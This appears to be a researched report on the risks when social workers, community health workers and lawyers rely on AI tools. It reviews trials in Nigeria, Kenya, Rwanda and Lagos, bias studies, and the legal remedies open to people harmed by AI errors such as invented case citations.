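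The original order required the department to block the tools until 5 November 2026, a month ago. OVIC does not appear to have extended or amended the order, and its page about the investigation has not changed since September 2024. It is unclear whether the department still blocks the tools. The instruction to staff had no end date, so it may outlast the blocks.

A ban was a reasonable response in 2024, when the department could not see what its staff typed into ChatGPT. But it also blocked harmless uses such as checking grammar, and a block on work devices does not stop staff from using ChatGPT on their own phones. The regulator recognised that the technology might improve and let the department apply for changes if it had good evidence. A current model would probably be less likely to describe that doll as a strength. Better models do not solve the privacy problem, though, because staff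 would still be sending families' details to an outside company.

### Who gets the blame

In the Victorian case, the regulator held the department responsible. The worker had resigned, which limited how much the department could find out. British social workers carry more of the risk themselves. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace study's finding that they "assume full responsibility" for the tools, which many accept as part of their professional ethics. The British Association of Social Workers' Professional Social Work Magazine reports the Institute's warning that they could face professional or legal consequences for errors that begin in the software, but it does not describe anyone who has been disciplined.

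It is fair to expect a social worker who was in the room to notice when an AI-generated note mentions suicide and nobody there did. Blaming her is less fair if her manager has doubled her visits, or if she could not have found the error by reading a single note.

Bruff said it was unclear who would be accountable if an AI error led to a wrong decision about someone's care, and that councils' rules differed. Some banned the tools in statutory work, which the law requires councils to do, while others were keen to use them wherever they could. England has had national guidance since 20 November 2026, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, but it is non-statutory.

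### Bias that a single note does not reveal

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, looked for a subtler error, gender bias in summaries of care records. He used the adult social care records of 617 people, according to Lepone (2025), in *AI-based gender bias could thwart care delivery, research finds*. Language models summarised two versions of each record that differed only in the person's gender, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

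LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in descriptions of men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, so the problem depends on which model a council's tool uses. Both models are now old, and newer ones may perform differently.

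Councils base the amount of care they provide on need, so a woman whose summary makes her sound more capable could get less help. Rickman measured the language of the summaries and did not test whether it changed anyone's care. If the language does affect care, careful checking may not protect her, because a social worker who reads that she manages well despite her limitations may find nothing false in it. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many summaries, and no individual worker has a reason to do that.

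### A small study in South Korea

In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI note-taking tool called Care Fish to four social workers who visited older people at home in South Korea. Over two weeks, the workers found that it picked up information they had missed in interviews. It also made errors, which they found and corrected as they re-entered the notes into their existing record system.

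The re-entry step may have helped, because someone can paste a finished draft in a few seconds without reading it, but has to look at what a note contains to re-enter it. But this test of a prototype involved four people, who knew that researchers were interested in how they used it. It can't show how many errors they missed, or whether they would have stayed as careful after a year with a full caseload.

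The workers also began to compare their own observations with the recording and the AI's citations, which they came to treat as a kind of authority. This could help when a worker has misremembered something, but it could do harm when what matters was never spoken, such as an empty fridge or a bruise.

Clients and workers also spoke differently when they expected to be recorded. British social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute something similar about children with bad memories of recorded police interviews. If an older woman plays down her difficulties because she is being recorded, she may not get the care she needs, even if the transcript is accurate word for word.

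## What is known about patients seen by community health workers?

For some patients, a community health worker is the only care nearby, so if she passes on an AI error, there may be nobody to catch it. Researchers have barely begun to study what happens to these patients. The best trials involve staff with years more training than community health workers. Those trials showed more clearly that AI improved what staff wrote down than that it improved patients' health.

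### Who the workers are

Community health workers are usually trained for a narrow set of tasks. They typically handle a few common problems by following set rules and refer everyone else to a clinic. According to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, and the government divides their job into 14 packages of work on subjects such as malaria and newborn health. India's best-known community health workers are called ASHAs.

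Nigeria's community health extension workers, despite the similar name, differ from community health workers in having a three-year diploma and a licence. They give basic preventive and curative care, normally under a nurse or doctor. But Abaluck, Pless and colleagues note in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026) that an extension worker may in practice be the main provider at a rural public clinic. Their plan, published before the trial as *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2025), explains that extension workers can order only a few tests, mostly rapid ones.

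Kenya's clinical officers study for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship. They diagnose and prescribe on their own and provide most of the country's primary care. They are not community health workers in the usual sense, so results from their clinics may not hold for lay workers who visit patients at home.

### Extension workers in Kano

Between January and May 2025, 21 extension workers examined 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, sent it to a language model for feedback and then revised it. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The physician later graded both versions of the worker's plan without knowing which one had benefited from AI. (A software error meant that physicians always saw the unaided plan first for the early patients,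 so Abaluck and colleagues used only the later 491 for the grading.)

After seeing the AI's feedback, the workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. They said the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases and reported an AI error in only 0.5%.

The physicians saw much less improvement. They found an error in 64% of the unaided plans, and the feedback lowered that share by about one percentage point, a change that could easily be chance. About 38% of unaided plans lacked a medicine the patient needed, and the feedback cut this by 2.5 points. It also led workers to order more tests that the physicians considered useless, about ten per 100 patients instead of eight.

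The laboratory results were similar. The researchers offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The AI's feedback led workers to add 27 anaemia tests, of which one (4%) was positive. In the researchers' own screening, 11% of patients had anaemia, so the AI was not good at identifying who should be tested. For malaria, the feedback led workers to drop 30 tests that would have been negative, saving money and time, but also one that would have been positive.

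In that last case, the AI correctly advised the worker to confirm that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker instead deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drugs. This patient would have received the correct medicine by luck, but the same mistake would have given an uninfected patient malaria drugs they did not need.

The AI made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Based on the published averages, workers accepted 37% of the suggestions that brought them closer and 34% of those that moved them away, so they barely filtered the suggestions. A second language model classified the suggestions, and a plan can differ from the physician's without being wrong, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

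Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic doctors to grade the plans for 59 patients from the written records alone. By their grading, the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, while the physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of less than four points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the pills. The study can't show which explanation is right, but the disagreement is a reason to be careful with any trial that judges care only from written records.

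For ethical reasons, nobody used the AI's feedback to treat patients, so the experiment has no data on patient outcomes. The patients were also sicker than extension workers are meant to handle. The workers said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician.

### Clinical officers in Nairobi

AI has influenced the care of patients at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Since 2024 its clinical officers have used AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and returns advice. In the first version, officers had to click a button to get the advice.

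Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, asked a panel of Kenyan doctors to review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. The doctors found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%) and considered 37 of those cases major. In one consultation, the officer followed bad advice and prescribed an antibiotic that the patient should not have had. The officers' own notes were a larger source of danger. The doctors had a safety concern about 37% of them before the AI gave any advice, and in 9% the possible harm was severe or life-threatening.

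The officers seemed to accept the wrong suggestions more readily than the right ones:

| Workers | Kind of advice | Share followed, fully or partly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension workers, Kano | Closer to the physician's plan | 37% |
| Extension workers, Kano | Further from the physician's plan | 34% |
| Clinical officers, Nairobi | Helpful | 22% |
| Clinical officers, Nairobi | Potentially harmful | 58% |

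Part of the gap in the Nairobi figures may come from how the reviewers counted. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the major cases, they found that many were judgement calls and most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. Officers could "follow" advice like that by doing nothing, but they usually had to change something to follow helpful advice. They left their notes unchanged in 62% of consultations. This fits the conjecture from experiments on automation bias that busy people do whatever takes least effort.

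The AI's advice led officers to remove or reduce a risk in 118 consultations, while harmful advice ended up in the final notes in 67. Follow-up reviews found that none of the 67 patients had been injured. But the study had no comparison group without AI, and the officers may have chosen to consult it about their harder cases.

Penda then rebuilt the tool so that it checks every visit in the background and interrupts the officer only for serious concerns. Penda randomly gave half its officers access, and Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits from early 2025 in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

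That is a large benefit if it is real, and the random assignment makes it more credible. But OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and the raters judged written records, as did the academic doctors in Kano who reached a favourable view. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and the callers reached fewer than four in ten patients.

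### The randomised trial with patient outcomes

The strongest test so far also took place at Penda. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, including death and symptoms that did not go away.

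Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The adjustment could reverse the result because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others. The adjusted estimate is better but imprecise, and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

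A larger trial could narrow this range, but Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said it would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, NPR report, Michigan Public, 2026). Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the officer does, so even a useful tool can prevent few failures.

The trial did find better notes when officers had AI. Reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate, though the AI made no detectable difference to how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure. The AI cost about four cents per patient, less than the saving on antibiotics.

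Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. His heart rate was high, so the tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day. Such cases are probably too rare to change a trial's average, but they matter a great deal to the families.

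The reviewers also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The reviewers thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Since they rated 92% of the alerts safe, most of the unjustified responses were presumably cases where officers did not fully follow good advice. If so, under-reliance was a bigger problem at Penda than automation bias, as it was among the Los Angeles caseworkers.

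Penda is also a favourable setting. Its clinics have laboratories, pharmacies, regular training and staff who audit the notes. A worker without these may have more to gain from a tool, because her unaided care is worse, but she is also less able to catch its errors or act on its good advice. The Penda results can't show which effect is larger.

### Written questions from Rwanda and Lagos

The largest study of AI involving community health workers tested it on the workers' questions but not on their patients. Rutunda and colleagues asked 101 workers in four Rwandan districts to describe typical cases and record the questions they would ask a clinician. This produced 5,609 usable questions. Five language models and local doctors and nurses answered them, and experts scored the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures.

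The models scored well above the doctors. On a five-point scale, the best two models averaged about 4.5, and one of them, Gemini 2, outscored the doctors by an average of 0.83 points. The doctors scored relatively low on omissions (3.38), probably because they wrote short answers. But a short answer may suit a worker in the middle of a home visit better than a thorough one, and the experts scored only the text, not how it affected what the worker did next.

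The questions were also clearer and more complete than those a real tool would receive. The workers had a day's training in how to describe a case. Nurses then discarded 1,534 of the 7,143 original recordings, about a fifth, because they were inaudible, incomplete or lacked information a clinician would need. Professional linguists corrected the transcripts of the rest. A chatbot used in the field would also receive the bad recordings, and it might answer them as confidently as the good ones.

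The study is good evidence that language models have enough knowledge to help community health workers. It is weak evidence about whether they would help in practice, because it did not observe any worker following or rejecting an answer and did not measure patient outcomes.

Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, studied what workers do with a chatbot's answers. In March 2024, 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 extension workers in Lagos each answered 15 common questions about pregnancy, newborns, contraception and sexual health, first on their own and then with ChatGPT-3.5, which was already an old model. Four clinicians rated the 1,080 answers without knowing which had involved AI.

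Answers written with ChatGPT scored higher on every measure, and extension workers and nurses improved more than doctors. The median completeness score for extension workers rose from 3 to 4 out of 5. Median accuracy and safety scores stayed at 4, though the distribution shifted upwards. Everyone answered without ChatGPT first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

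The answers written with AI were also 60% longer and scored at a higher reading level on a standard formula. Eight women who judged a sample of the answers still tended to find the ones written with AI easier to understand, but all eight had at least a secondary education, and a patient with less schooling might have struggled.

Munnee and colleagues did not count harmful suggestions or follow any patients. The raters agreed less about safety than about anything else they scored, so the safety scores are a poor guide to how often an answer could have hurt someone.

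### What the advice leaves out

In a 28-year-old woman, pain in the lower right abdomen might come from appendicitis or from a pregnancy growing outside the womb, which can kill her. In one 2024 Penda consultation, the AI advised on a patient like this without suggesting a pregnancy test.

The December 2025 version of the NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues gives the best estimate of how often such omissions could cause serious harm. The researchers asked 31 language models for advice on 100 real cases that American primary care doctors had asked a specialist about. They scored the answers against specialists' ratings of the possible actions, as in their trial with doctors.

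The worst models, including GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, made at least one severely harmful error in 22% of cases. The best made one in about 9%, and included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and LiSA 1.0, a system that looks up medical sources. Omissions made up 77% of the severe errors but only about half of all harmful errors, because milder errors were more often bad recommendations. Newer models have replaced most of these, and current error rates are probably lower.

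The 77% is partly a product of the test. Even if advice had been chosen at random, 64% of its severe errors would have been omissions, because the specialists' lists contained many important actions that were easy to miss. The models still left out important actions more than this would predict. However, every model made severe errors in fewer cases than if every patient had been told that no action was needed, which would have caused a severe error in about 29% of cases.

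These percentages don't apply directly to community health work. The cases were hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, whereas a village health worker mostly sees coughs, fevers and routine pregnancies. But a doctor can often supply a missing step from memory. A lay worker with narrow training is less likely to notice that anything is missing, so a larger share of a model's omissions could reach her patients.

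### Trusting the machine

*How Do You Explain ChatGPT to a Community Health Worker?* (Vota, 2025) describes an interview study in rural Uttar Pradesh, India, in which community health workers watched a video of an app diagnosing pneumonia. They trusted the app almost unconditionally, and Vota reports that they would often defer to AI over their own expertise. One said, "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy." Many also assumed it could diagnose nearly anything, including cancer and hunger.

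When the interviewers asked workers what they would do if the app gave a wrong diagnosis, 12 said they would run it two or three times until it gave the answer they expected. These workers would be relying on their own view of what the answer should be, not purely deferring to the app. But rerunning the app would be a bad way to check a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. A worker who keeps asking may eventually get the answer she had in mind, right or wrong, and take it as confirmation.

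Eight workers did not know what they would do if the app stopped working. Vota asks whether a bad connection, a broken phone and a mistake by the model might all look the same to the worker, though the interviews did not establish this. If they do, it would matter because trying again makes sense when the signal drops, but after a wrong diagnosis the worker should stop using the app for that patient and call a clinic.

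The interviews probably took place before language models were in common use. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, by Okolo and colleagues, as an early study of ASHAs that predates such models. The workers were also reacting to a video, and might have trusted the app less if they had used it and it had failed them a few times. In a later study, ASHAs used diagnostic tools that displayed simple visual explanations of their predictions, and many misread them. So showing a worker the reasons for an AI's answer may not help her judge it.

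The Lagos study offers similar evidence about better-trained workers. Extension workers gave a median answer of 1 on a five-point scale, the strongest denial, when asked whether they had sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT, while doctors and nurses gave 2.5. Extension workers also trusted their usual resources less than doctors did. Each group had only 12 people, but the results suggest that workers with the least training to catch an error may also be the least inclined to look for one.

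### Good advice in the wrong place

Advice that is correct in a textbook can be wrong for a particular patient because of where she lives. Language is the easiest part of this to measure. When Rutunda and colleagues asked questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, four of the five models scored only 0.15 points lower on average than in English, but the fifth, Meditron, produced nothing usable. An organisation that tested a tool only in English could buy one that fails completely in the language its workers speak.

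Local shorthand causes errors even in English. Kenyan officers write "FGC" for "fair general condition", but AI Consult read it as "female genital circumcision". It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. An officer would probably dismiss the first mistake, but the second could lead a less experienced worker to send a healthy patient to hospital.

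Limited supplies can also make an AI's advice harder to follow. The reviewers at Penda found that 99% of the AI's answers agreed with local guidelines, but its inappropriate answers often suggested a test the clinics did not offer or a drug not on the local list. Penda's officers had a laboratory and a pharmacy on the premises. A community health worker may carry a thermometer, a few rapid tests and a small stock of medicines, so much more of a model's standard advice would be impossible to follow. A family told to buy a drug the nearest shop does not stock might spend days looking for it, or give up. Penda's officers also lost confidence in the tool after answers like these, which may have led them to ignore some of its good advice.

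The right advice can depend on the distance to a hospital. Suppose a chatbot advises a worker to refer a feverish child if she is no better by tomorrow. That may be sensible when the hospital is half an hour away. If the journey takes a day, the worker may need to send the child now, while she is still well enough to travel. Too much caution can also do harm, because an unnecessary trip could use up a week's income and make the family less willing to go next time. None of these studies varied the distance to a hospital, and in Kano the physician was on site.

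### Why an injury might leave no record

None of these studies identified a patient harmed by AI advice. The studies in Kano, Rwanda and Lagos could not have done so, because no patient was treated on the basis of the advice. At Penda, independent reviewers examined all 33 serious adverse events during the randomised trial (27 hospital admissions and six deaths) and linked none of them to the tool.

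That is reassuring about common injuries but not about rare ones, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge. If researchers observe *n* patients and see no injury, the true rate could still be as high as roughly

3 ÷ *n*,

which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The AI group had 4,693 patients in the main analysis, so the tool could seriously injure one patient in 1,600 and the trial might well have found nothing. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day. At that rate, more than 200 people a year could be injured in its clinics alone. There is no evidence that this is happening, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

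The calculation also assumes that reviewers would recognise an injury caused by AI. They might if the tool recommended a dangerous dose. But if the tool fails to mention a danger sign, the officer misses it too and the patient dies, the death looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and it is hard to tell whether the patient would have lived had the officer worked alone.

Penda stores what the officer wrote, what the AI replied and what the officer changed, and its staff review any case in which a patient has an adverse event. A community health worker who types a question into a chatbot on her own phone may leave no such record. For an injury to become public, someone would have to learn that the patient got worse, know that the worker had used AI, recover the answer and report it to a body that publishes such cases. The worker may be the only person who knows she used the chatbot, and she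 could have good reason to fear blame.

Countries already collect reports of side effects from medicines and faults in medical devices, and these systems are a model for this. A similar system for AI would need to record which version of the tool the worker used, what it advised and whether she followed the advice. Agweyu and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring but note that the regulatory status of these tools is unclear. They see little reason for developers or clinics to do it unless the law requires it.

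The alternative, checking the answers before anyone gets hurt, is expensive. Each AI answer cost less than half a cent, while the experts in the Rwandan study earned about $9 for each assessment. Rutunda and colleagues calculated that even at a tenth of that rate, checking one question per community health worker per working day would cost Rwanda more than $13 million a year.

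## Can the affected person get the decision reversed or be compensated?

Someone harmed by an AI error that a worker let through may want to undo a decision, correct a record or recover money. These are separate legal aims, and achieving one doesn't necessarily achieve the others. A court can cancel an eviction without reimbursing the tenant for weeks in a motel, and a patient can win damages while the wrong diagnosis stays in her file. The affected person usually has to notice the mistake, start each procedure herself and prove her case.

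The affected person rarely has to prove that AI caused the mistake. The Ninth Circuit explained in *LNU* that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false brief, wherever the falsehood came from. But she does have to learn that there was a mistake, and she has less reason to look for one if she doesn't know that a worker relied on AI.

| Aim | Route | What she has to show | Usual deadline |
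| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undo a decision | Reopen a US federal civil judgment because of a lawyer's mistake | The neglect was excusable | A reasonable time, at most one year |
| Undo a decision | Reopen a US deportation case | Her lawyer was incompetent and this harmed her case | 90 days |
| Undo a decision | SNAP hearing | The agency's decision was wrong | 90 days |
| Correct a record | Request under UK or EU data protection law | The information is inaccurate | None for her; the organisation has a month to respond |
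| Recover money | Sue a lawyer in California | Negligence, and a better result without it | One year from discovery, at most four from the mistake |
| Recover money | Sue a lawyer in England | Negligence that caused a loss | Six years, sometimes longer if she discovers it late |

### When a lawyer's mistake binds the client

William Link sued a railway company after his vehicle collided with a train. Six years later his lawyer missed a meeting with the judge. The lawyer had telephoned that morning to say he was busy with papers for another court, but the judge dismissed the case two hours after the meeting was due to start. In *Link v. Wabash Railroad Co* (1962), four of the seven U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part upheld the dismissal, partly because of earlier delays. They reasoned that Link had chosen his lawyer and could not escape the acts of a "freely selected agent". They said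 he could sue the lawyer for malpractice (professional negligence) if the work was poor enough, and that keeping the case alive would have penalised the railway for the lawyer's failings.

This reasoning is weaker for people who can't afford to choose their lawyer. Farris didn't choose the lawyer who filed CoCounsel's invented quotations, and a tenant facing eviction takes whichever law centre has room. Courts still generally hold that civil legal aid clients are bound by their lawyers' mistakes.

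The Alabama Supreme Court applied a harsh version of the rule to AI errors in *Ibach v. Stewart* (McCool, 2026). Laurie Ibach and her brother Mark sued their uncle over two family trusts, and a trial court ruled that they had filed too late. Most of the authorities in their lawyer's appeal briefs were misquoted or did not exist. In a footnote to the second brief, he apologised for errors in the first, promised that "[t]he mistake will not recur", and then cited two more nonexistent cases. The court dismissed the appeal. It also refused to let the clients' remaining lawyer file new briefs, because a second attempt would be unfair to the uncle.

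The justices disagreed about who should suffer for the fake citations. Justice Cook thought courts should generally punish the lawyer and not the client, but accepted dismissal because the lawyer's conduct was so bad. Justice Sellers objected that the clients had surely never authorised fake citations. He would have ruled against them anyway, because he saw no error in the trial court's decision. If he was right, the clients lost a hearing because of the citations but would not have received the inheritance anyway. Justice Mendheim thought the clients would apparently have done better representing themselves.

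Farris and Alvarez got new lawyers and new briefs after similar errors, probably because they were appealing in criminal cases, where the constitution guarantees a competent lawyer for a first appeal. Civil clients have no such guarantee, and some have lost completely. Charlotin lists an Oregon case from December 2025, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which the court struck out the briefs and dismissed claims "with prejudice", so the plaintiff can't bring them again.

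It is often hard to tell whether the AI error changed the result. For example, the litigants in two US cases might have lost even with error-free briefs. In one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026), a patient who had sued a hospital failed to get a new trial after the patient's lawyer relied on invented precedents. In the other, an Illinois mother lost her appeal against an order ending her rights to her two children, and the legal blog internetcases reports that the appeal contained fictitious AI citations.

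A person has a better chance of getting a decision reversed when the AI error came from the other side and ended up in the decision itself. Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that the Georgia Supreme Court cancelled an order denying Hannah Payne a new trial for murder. The ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* adds that the prosecutor had used AI to draft the order that the trial judge relied on. Payne remains convicted, but a court has to consider her request again.

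### Exceptions for excusable neglect and abandonment

American courts can reopen a civil judgment in some circumstances. In federal court, a request based on a mistake or excusable neglect must be made within one year, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Back from the Brink*. The Eastern District of California's *Johnson v. Chan* (2020) restates the general rule that a lawyer's malpractice is not usually grounds for reopening a judgment, although a lawyer's error can sometimes count as excusable neglect. Judges consider the harm to the opponent, the length of the delay, the reason for it and whether the lawyer acted in good faith.

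Clients whose lawyers were very careless can be denied relief under both the rule for excusable neglect and the catch-all rule. The Alaska Supreme Court agreed that one woman's attorneys had been inexcusably neglectful, so she could not use the excusable neglect rule. She could not use the catch-all rule either, because her attorneys had not abandoned her. A judge would probably also find it inexcusable for a lawyer to file an AI draft without checking it.

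The leading case on abandonment is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Maples v. Thomas* (2012). Cory Maples was on death row in Alabama, and two volunteer lawyers from a New York firm were challenging his conviction. Both left the firm without telling him or the court. When the court rejected his petition, its letters to them came back unopened, his local lawyer did nothing, and the 42 days he had to appeal ran out. The justices said Maples would have been bound by the missed deadline if his lawyers had merely been negligent, but he was not bound because they had stopped acting for him. He still had to show that missing the deadline had harmed his case.

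A lawyer who files an unchecked AI draft has done the job badly but has not abandoned the client. The exception for abandoned clients might apply if an office left software to run a case with no lawyer acting at all. The client would also have to find out that this had happened. Maples learned of his missed deadline only because a lawyer for the state wrote to him directly.

### Ineffective assistance in criminal cases

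Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a convicted person can get a new trial, sentence or appeal by proving that their lawyer's work fell below a reasonable professional standard and that there is a reasonable probability the result would have been different without the errors. In federal court, prisoners normally have one year after their conviction becomes final to raise this claim.

An invented citation should easily meet the first part of the test but will often fail the second, because a judge who notices that the case doesn't exist can ignore it and apply the real law. The defendant therefore needs to identify something that mattered, such as a good argument the AI draft left out, and may need another lawyer to find it.

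The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fugees Rapper Pras Michel Not Entitled to New Trial* describes a 2024 ruling that denied Michel a new trial. His lawyer had used an AI program to write part of the closing argument, which wrongly credited Michel's band with a line from a Puff Daddy song. The judge found that AI had produced the passage but saw no reasonable probability that the right lyric would have changed the verdict. Michel also argued that his lawyer had a financial interest in the program. Proving an actual conflict of interest would have spared him from having to show an effect on the verdict, the second part of the *Strickland* test, but the judge found that the lawyer had no stake in the program's maker. The company had announced the use of its program in a press release, so Michel had an unusually easy way to learn about it.

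Defendants can get relief more easily when the error is a missed deadline. In *Roe v. Flores-Ortega* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a defendant whose lawyer unreasonably failed to file an appeal only has to show that he would have appealed, not that he would have won. If an AI tool miscalculated the deadline for a first appeal and the lawyer didn't check, the client should have a good chance of getting the appeal back.

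This protection is mostly limited to criminal trials and first appeals. *Bowen v. Department of Transportation*, a federal employment case, explains that an employee's right to be represented did not include a right to effective representation. Tenants and benefits claimants normally lack that right too.

### The extra steps for immigrants

People facing deportation can ask the immigration authorities to reopen a case because their lawyer was incompetent. Under *Matter of Lozada* (1988), the client must describe in a sworn statement what the lawyer agreed to do and what went wrong, and give the lawyer a chance to respond. The client must also say whether she has complained to the lawyer's professional regulator and, if not, why.

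In July 2026, the Board of Immigration Appeals made the last step more demanding in *Matter of L-R-M-C- & V-A-M-M-*. A mother and daughter from Honduras had until 2 June 2023 to appeal, but their lawyer did not successfully file until 25 July. They later provided proof of mailing a complaint about him, but not a copy of it. The Board decided that applicants must provide both or explain why they did not complain. It gave the family 30 days to send the copy.

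The Board wants to prevent lawyers from cooperating with clients to delay deportation, and it was particularly suspicious because the family's new lawyer worked at the same firm as the old one. The concern is reasonable, and sending a copy is little work for someone who already has one. But a client who speaks little English may never learn that her brief cited a nonexistent case, and if she doesn't know, she can't swear a statement about it or file a complaint. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *It's Time to Change the Lozada Standard* describes a Senate bill that would abolish the complaint requirement.

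Some of these claims succeed. In *Buckley v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court found that the Board had wrongly refused to reopen a Colombian woman's appeal after her lawyer failed to file a brief. An AI-written brief with invented cases may be harder to complain about than a missing brief, because the client has to show what a competent lawyer would have written.

### Sanctions and compensation

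A sanction is not meant to compensate the client for their loss. In *Ibach*, the lawyer had to pay $17,200 to the uncle his clients were suing and double costs to the court, while the clients got nothing. The Ninth Circuit's rules allow it to order restitution, but it did not order any in *LNU*.

The High Court of Justice explained in *Ayinde* that English judges can make a wasted costs order if a lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused "a party" unnecessary costs and the order is just. "A party" could include the lawyer's own client. But legal aid clients have often paid no legal costs, and the order would not compensate them for losing a home. American bar associations run funds for cheated clients, but these generally cover theft and dishonesty, not careless research.

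A malpractice claim is therefore the main way for a client to get compensation. The client has to prove that the lawyer was negligent and that the negligence caused her a loss, which often means showing how the original case would have ended without it. The clients in *Ibach* would have to show that an appeal with real citations could have succeeded, but Justice Sellers has already written that it could not.

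Suppose a tenant had a 40% chance of defeating an eviction that cost her £15,000, and her solicitor's negligence lost her that chance. An English court can award her 40% of the loss, or £6,000. Most American courts would award her nothing, because she would probably have lost anyway. English clients can also complain free of charge to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order lawyers to pay up to £50,000 for poor service. They usually have a year to complain, starting from the mistake or from when they should have known about it.

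Criminal defendants face another obstacle, often called the exoneration rule. In many American states, a convicted person can't win damages from his defence lawyer until a court overturns the conviction. California also requires him to prove he was innocent. Farris pleaded guilty, so a rule like California's would bar his claim even if a bad brief added a year to his sentence, unless the court made an exception for sentencing errors.

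Whether a client harmed by an AI error can sue may depend on who employed the lawyer. In *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981), the Supreme Court held that public defenders doing a lawyer's ordinary work do not act for the state, so clients can't bring a federal civil rights claim over that work. Clients may still have a malpractice claim under state law, but some states give public defenders immunity. Minnesota's highest court granted it in 1993, partly because public defenders can't turn down cases when they have too many. The clients whose lawyers have the least time to check an AI draft may therefore have the weakest claim to compensation.

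### Whether the client finds out

Some courts have at least required that clients be told what happened. The Ninth Circuit gave the *LNU* attorneys ten days to send its order to their clients in every pending case. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 and ordered that his client receive a copy of its opinion, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion*.

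These orders come only after a court has caught the error. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit listed telling clients about AI use only as a step that "may" be relevant. The American Bar Association's ethics committee said in 2018 that lawyers must tell current clients about serious mistakes, but that the association's model rules do not require them to tell former clients. Someone who got 20 minutes of advice becomes a former client almost immediately.

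Evidence of AI use can also be deleted. In April 2025 a senior colleague advised the barrister in *Ayinde* to delete the list of cases she had given as her source. She did, so the court could not examine it, and neither could a client who suspected AI use. The client could still have sued over the false citations, because failing to check them would be negligent wherever they came from.

### Appealing against a benefits decision

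American benefits claimants have stronger rights to challenge a decision than most legal clients. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because an eligible person could otherwise have nothing to live on while she waits. The state must notify her of its reasons and let her speak and question witnesses. An impartial official must base the decision on the evidence presented at the hearing. She can bring a lawyer, but the state doesn't have to provide one. The Court later allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing.

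A household normally has 90 days to request a SNAP hearing, and the state must usually decide within 60 days. To keep its benefits in the meantime, the household generally has to request the hearing within the ten or so days before the cut takes effect. If it loses, it has to repay the benefits it received while waiting. Benefits don't continue past the end of the period for which the agency approved them. Many cut-offs happen at renewal, so those households can't keep their benefits while they wait, and new applicants have none to keep.

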